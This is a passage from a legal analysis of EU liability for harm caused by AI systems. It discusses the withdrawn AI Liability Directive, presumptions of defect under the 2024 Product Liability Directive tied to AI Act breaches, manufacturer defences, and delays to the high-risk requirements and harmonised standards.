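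One reason for the limits is that a single error in a popular investment program could cost thousands of people money at once, and their losses could lead to further losses for others. Danda warns against letting liability expand without bounds. Ebers's list shows where strict liability ends, but anyone who wants to extend it would still have to say where the new limit should be.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

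Unlike the new Product Liability Directive, the AI Liability Directive would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, so it could have helped both individuals and businesses sue operators as well as manufacturers.

Under the AI Liability Directive, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence if the claimant made a plausible case that the system had caused damage. The court could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. Suppose a factory neglected to monitor a robot arm as the law required, and the arm later struck a visitor's van. The van's owner would have had to prove the neglect, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the arm's behaviour, and prove that the arm damaged the van. The court would then have presumed that the neglect led to the arm's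 behaviour unless the factory proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

Neither the presumption nor disclosure would have created a new right to compensation, so the outcome of Ebers's incidents would still have depended on national law. German tort law generally doesn't compensate pure economic loss caused by mere carelessness, while French law has no such general bar. German investors would therefore probably have lost their claims despite the presumption, unless they had a contractual claim or the company had broken a law meant to protect them. The presumption might have helped French investors. The same difference between German and French law would have affected TurboTax customers who had no contractual claim. Disclosure would not have helped the investors or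 the TurboTax customers, because the AI Act does not generally class trading software or tax chatbots as high-risk.

The false statement plainly came from Bing, so the professor's difficulty would have been proving that Microsoft had acted carelessly. The presumption would not have helped with that, because it applied only once the claimant had established fault. The job seekers might have gained more, because a disclosure order could have revealed how the errors arose if the company had used a high-risk recruitment system.

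The proposal would have filled a gap most clearly for damage to business property, which national tort law commonly protects but the 2024 Directive does not. This would include the van in the factory example if its owner used it only for work. But the proposal would not have closed the gap Ebers found in 2021 for careful operators, because a court could not have applied the presumption without fault.

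Ebers notes that the AI Liability Directive relied on the AI Act's risk categories, which the 2024 Directive does not use to decide who is liable. He adds that the AI Liability Directive could have applied to state liability, as the Commission noted in its explanatory memorandum, because the AI Act binds public authorities. If a tax office wrongly flagged someone for fraud, the victim might have used the presumption in a claim against the state. Ebers concludes that the 2024 Directive does not cover state liability, because a manufacturer must be acting in the course of a business. This is convincing for the tax office, but not for every public body. The hospitals in *Veedfald* were public, and a public body that develops AI for an economic activity could still be liable as its manufacturer.

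### Withdrawal and alternatives

In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a web page tracking the proposal, records disagreement over whether to continue with it. Axel Voss, the member responsible for the proposal, still planned a draft report for June 2025 and a final vote in February 2026, and the Polish presidency of the Council also wanted to continue. But in May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it.

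The committee had a point about timing, since neither the 2024 Directive nor the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems applied yet. Its claim that the proposal was unnecessary is harder to defend, because the 2024 Directive does not cover claims against operators as such and leaves out whole categories of damage. The Commission argued that victims of AI should have the same protection as victims of other technologies, and that argument still applies even though product liability has improved. A stronger objection is that the proposal did too little. In his footnotes, Ebers cites an article in which Wagner describes the proposal as "much smoke, little fire" (translated from the German) and another in which the legal scholar Philipp Hacker calls the Commission's approach to AI liability "half-hearted".

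Hacker also wrote a study that Parliament's research service published in September 2024. He recommended that the directive cover general-purpose AI and other software, and eventually become a regulation on software liability. He also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. In 2022, the European Law Institute had instead suggested a common European rule making companies liable for breaches of product safety law, but the legislators did not adopt it.

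In July 2025 Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study in which the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. This would help people harmed despite an operator's care more directly than the AI Liability Directive, because they would not have to prove fault. It would do little for TurboTax's customers or the investors unless lawmakers also extended it beyond high-risk systems and allowed compensation for pure economic loss.

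## Can a breach of the AI Act help a victim prove that an AI system was defective?

Under Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive, victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In his 2025 chapter, Ebers asks whether victims can prove the defect by relying on the manufacturer's breach of the AI Act. He uses competition law as his model.

### The model from competition law

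If the European Commission finds that several companies fixed prices, their customers can sue for the overcharge without having to prove the price-fixing themselves, which lawyers call a follow-on action. Article 16(1) of Regulation 1/2003 forbids national courts to contradict the Commission's decision, so they treat its findings as settled if both cases concern the same conduct and company. National courts must also follow final decisions of their own competition authority. They must accept decisions from other member states at least as prima facie evidence, which is enough for a finding unless the other side casts real doubt on it.

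Ebers finds no such rule in AI law. If a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, decides that a system breaches the Act, a civil court must still judge for itself whether the system was defective. The 2024 Directive mentions the AI Act in its recitals but not in its articles. The articles do, however, repeatedly refer to product safety law, and the AI Act is largely product safety law. Ebers bases his argument on these references and calls the result a follow-on action that is "not genuine" (translated from the German).

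His argument mainly concerns high-risk AI systems, since Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set safety requirements only for them.

### Safety rules, standards and recalls

Under Article 7(1) of the 2024 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Ebers concludes that legal safety requirements are a minimum, so a system that falls below them is defective as long as the rule it breaks protects an interest that the Directive also protects, such as health. He considers this mostly a clarification, because courts already assumed that people are entitled to expect products to comply with the law.

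The rule often won't help victims much on its own, because the AI Act describes its requirements only in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a figure. The Act leaves such details to providers (the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name) and to harmonised standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

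Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law because of their legal effects. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Ebers therefore considers a breach of such a standard prima facie evidence of a defect, as German courts have long done with technical standards. A manufacturer could answer that its alternative solution was just as safe. This seems the right balance for a voluntary standard, since it helps the victim prove a defect while still letting the manufacturer innovate.

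Article 7(2)(g) also requires courts to consider recalls and other safety measures, whether an authority orders them or the company acts on its own. Recital 34 adds that such measures do not alone create a presumption of a defect. Ebers thinks they can still serve as prima facie evidence, but that this evidence loses its force if the authority overlooked relevant circumstances or the company acted on a mere suspicion.

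Ebers's case is stronger for official orders than for voluntary recalls. An authority that orders a recall has normally investigated the system, whereas a careful company may recall a product before it knows whether anything is wrong. If courts routinely treated voluntary recalls as evidence of a defect, companies would have a reason to delay them.

### When a breach creates a presumption

Article 10(2)(b) helps victims more, because it requires the court to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". The manufacturer can rebut this presumption only by disproving the defect, not just by raising doubts about it. Ebers examines which duties in the AI Act count as such requirements.

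| Duty in the AI Act | Can a breach create the presumption? | Ebers's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Yes | It serves to identify and reduce dangers |
| Data quality and governance (Article 10) | Yes | It protects health and safety as well as fundamental rights |
| Logging (Article 12) | Yes | It helps providers and operators notice dangers in time |
| Information for operators, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 13 to 15) | Yes | They protect health, at least in part |
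| Technical documentation (Article 11) | No | It only helps authorities to inspect systems |
| Declaration of conformity and CE marking (Articles 47 and 48) | No | Their absence does not create a danger |

Several of the qualifying duties have more than one purpose. The data rules, for instance, also aim to prevent discrimination, for which the 2024 Directive provides no compensation. Ebers thinks it is enough that preventing the harm that occurred is one of a rule's purposes. Even German law, which he considers stricter than most on this point, accepts that.

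Breaching a harmonised standard probably does not count, because these standards are voluntary and Article 10(2)(b) requires a "mandatory" rule. Ebers does not rule out that the Court of Justice will decide otherwise, because of the legal weight it already gives these standards.

Ebers's distinction between logs and technical documentation is not entirely clear-cut. Logs help prevent harm if a system repeats a mistake and someone reads them, but for the first victim they are mainly evidence, as the documentation is. Recital 46 settles the point in favour of logs, because it expressly mentions products that lack a legally required means of recording information about their operation. Missing documentation may still help victims. Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, a co-editor of the 2025 volume whom Ebers cites, points out that it can make a defect excessively difficult to prove, which is one of the conditions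 for a separate presumption in Article 10(4).

Ebers also excludes rules about how people use AI. He includes Article 5's prohibited practices among these rules because they mainly concern conduct, such as manipulation, rather than the properties of a system. A later amendment weakens this argument. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to recital 12, the ban on selling such systems also covers those that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images because they lack adequate safeguards, which is a requirement for the product itself. Recital 11 mentions lasting psychological harm, so a victim with a medically recognised condition could argue that a breach creates the presumption of defectiveness.

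### Disclosure and the other presumptions

The claimant must fully prove the breach, and Ebers expects this to be difficult because outsiders rarely know what a company did to comply with the AI Act. He adds that courts must not demand so much proof that a claim becomes practically impossible, since this would violate the EU principle of effectiveness.

Under Article 9 of the 2024 Directive, once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), asks how a company could do that with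 source code, and whether the result would have to be understandable to a layperson or to an expert.

The right to disclosure also has limits for victims. It exists only in court proceedings, so people must sue before they see the evidence, unless national law allows earlier access. It covers only evidence that the defendant has. If a hospital holds an AI system's logs and the patient sues only the manufacturer, Article 9 does not oblige the hospital to disclose the logs. Defendants can also request evidence from the claimant.

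Article 10 contains four other presumptions, all of them rebuttable:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- It presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
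- It presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The last of these may help more victims of AI than the presumption based on a breach, because it doesn't depend on the AI Act and so covers systems that are not high-risk. It also partly answers Borghetti's objection about the difficulty and cost of proof. But claimants still have to show that a defect is likely, which may require an expert.

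### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses diagnostic software to examine lung scans. The software misses a patient's tumour, and treatment starts eight months late. Assume that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems already apply to the software.

If the program has no log function, the patient can rely on Article 10(2)(b). They have to show that the AI Act required the program to keep logs and that it kept none, which an expert or the hospital could probably confirm. The court then presumes that the program was defective. The manufacturer may try to rebut this presumption by showing that the program found tumours as reliably as people are entitled to expect. A single missed tumour doesn't disprove such reliability, because no diagnostic method finds every tumour.

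The patient must also prove the damage, which here means that the disease got worse. Causation is harder to prove, because the court would presume it only if the harm were typical of the defect. A missed tumour is typical of an inaccurate program but not of one that merely keeps no logs. The Directive does not make clear whether a court that presumes a defect because of missing logs may also treat the program as inaccurate when deciding causation. If it may not, the patient would have to rely on Article 10(4). Without logs, it may be excessively difficult to reconstruct how the program processed the scan, but the patient would still have to show that the program's failure probably caused the harm, for instance with evidence from a radiologist that the tumour was visible on the original scan and that earlier treatment would have helped.

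Now suppose the program keeps proper logs but has no CE mark, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. In Ebers's view, the missing mark alone creates no presumption, because the program would have examined the scan the same way with it. The patient has to find a breach that matters for safety. The missing mark may suggest that nobody checked the program properly, which could help justify a request for the risk assessment and test results. If these show that the training data contained hardly any patients of the same age, the patient may be able to prove a breach of the data rules, and the harm would be much more consistent with that defect than with missing logs.

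In both cases the manufacturer might blame a doctor who also missed the tumour on the scan. Under Article 13(1), a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if the defect also caused the harm.

### What the manufacturer can say in its defence

A manufacturer that complied with the AI Act has a good argument that its product was not defective, but a court can still find that it was. Under Article 7(2)(f) of the Product Liability Directive, safety requirements are only one of the circumstances that courts consider. Ebers explains that people may expect more than the legal minimum, especially if the rules have fallen behind technical progress or if use of the product has revealed new dangers. Compliance with standards does not rule out a defect either.

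In the same volume, Clemens Danda gives another reason not to equate compliance with safety. Product safety law often lets manufacturers define what a product is for, so they might limit their liability by defining its purpose narrowly. Article 7(2)(b) instead refers to reasonably foreseeable use. If a company sells its diagnostic program only as a second opinion but can foresee that busy hospitals will rely on it alone, a court can take that reliance into account.

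The manufacturer has to prove any defence under Article 11. One defence applies if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. Ebers expects it to succeed rarely, because the AI Act is too general to force a company to build a system in a particular unsafe way. Another, the development-risks defence, applies if the defect was undiscoverable. Following a harmonised standard is not enough for this defence either, since standards can lag behind scientific and technical knowledge. The manufacturer must now also show that the defect was undiscoverable while it still controlled the product, so a company that keeps updating its software cannot rely only on what was known at release. Member states that already exclude this defence may continue to do so, but they can introduce new exclusions only for specific categories of products and under strict conditions.

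Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, so it gives manufacturers little protection for most AI systems that still receive updates.

Lawyers disagree about whether manufacturers can invoke the AI Act's presumption of conformity in a civil court. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice stated that anyone who challenges such a presumption must show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is inadequate. A. Kapoor, who edits a commentary on the German Product Liability Act, replies that the presumption applies only between companies and market surveillance authorities. S. Wende, writing in that commentary, also rejects it in product liability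 cases. Mayrhofer argues more narrowly that the presumptions in Article 10 of the 2024 Directive take priority because they are more specific, so a court must still presume a defect if a product that meets every standard obviously malfunctions. Ebers agrees, but he sees no reason to deny the manufacturer the presumption of conformity where none of the victim's presumptions applies.

The dispute probably matters less than it seems, because the AI Act's presumption concerns conformity with the Act, and a system can conform to it and still be less safe than people may expect. The presumption would mainly affect patients who rely on a breach of the Act under Article 10(2)(b). They have to prove that breach anyway, but if Ebers is right and the program met the relevant standard, they would also have to show that the standard was inadequate.

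### Requirements that do not apply yet

When Ebers's chapter appeared in 2025, the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

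For up to 20 months after the new liability rules start to apply in December 2026, companies can therefore sell high-risk systems that are subject to those rules but not yet to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The later date matters more for Ebers's argument because it covers medical devices and other regulated products, which can injure people. Stand-alone systems that select job applicants or students mostly cause discrimination or financial loss, which the Directive does not compensate.

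Some systems may never have to meet the requirements. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling further units without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

The Omnibus also moves some duties out of the AI Act. For machinery, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and certain other products, the Commission can limit AI Act duties where sector rules offer equivalent protection. This need not harm victims, because Article 10(2)(b) covers mandatory safety requirements in any EU or national law, but a patient's lawyer may have to look for the logging duty in a different law.

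The standards are also late. The Commission had asked for them by 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if the public consultation, called the enquiry, goes well. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). That month, the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity as under development. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and logging (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) had reached the enquiry stage in May.

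According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gains its full legal effect, a presumption of conformity, only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the AI Act and a reference to it has appeared in the Official Journal. Even then, EN 18286 would be of limited use to victims because it concerns how a provider organises its work. A breach of it is weaker evidence that a particular program is unsafe than a breach of a standard on accuracy or data would be.

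The delay does not change Ebers's reading of the 2024 Directive, but for now it deprives victims of most of the AI-specific rules on which they could base a claim. Until then, victims can rely on older safety laws, such as the Medical Devices Regulation, and on the presumptions in Article 10 that do not require a breach. They can also argue that people may expect a system to keep logs or undergo proper testing even before the AI Act requires it. This argument could become stronger after August 2028, when newly designed competitors have to meet the requirements. However, under Article 7(3) a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a patient harmed by an exempt older model would need to show why that model was itself unsafe.
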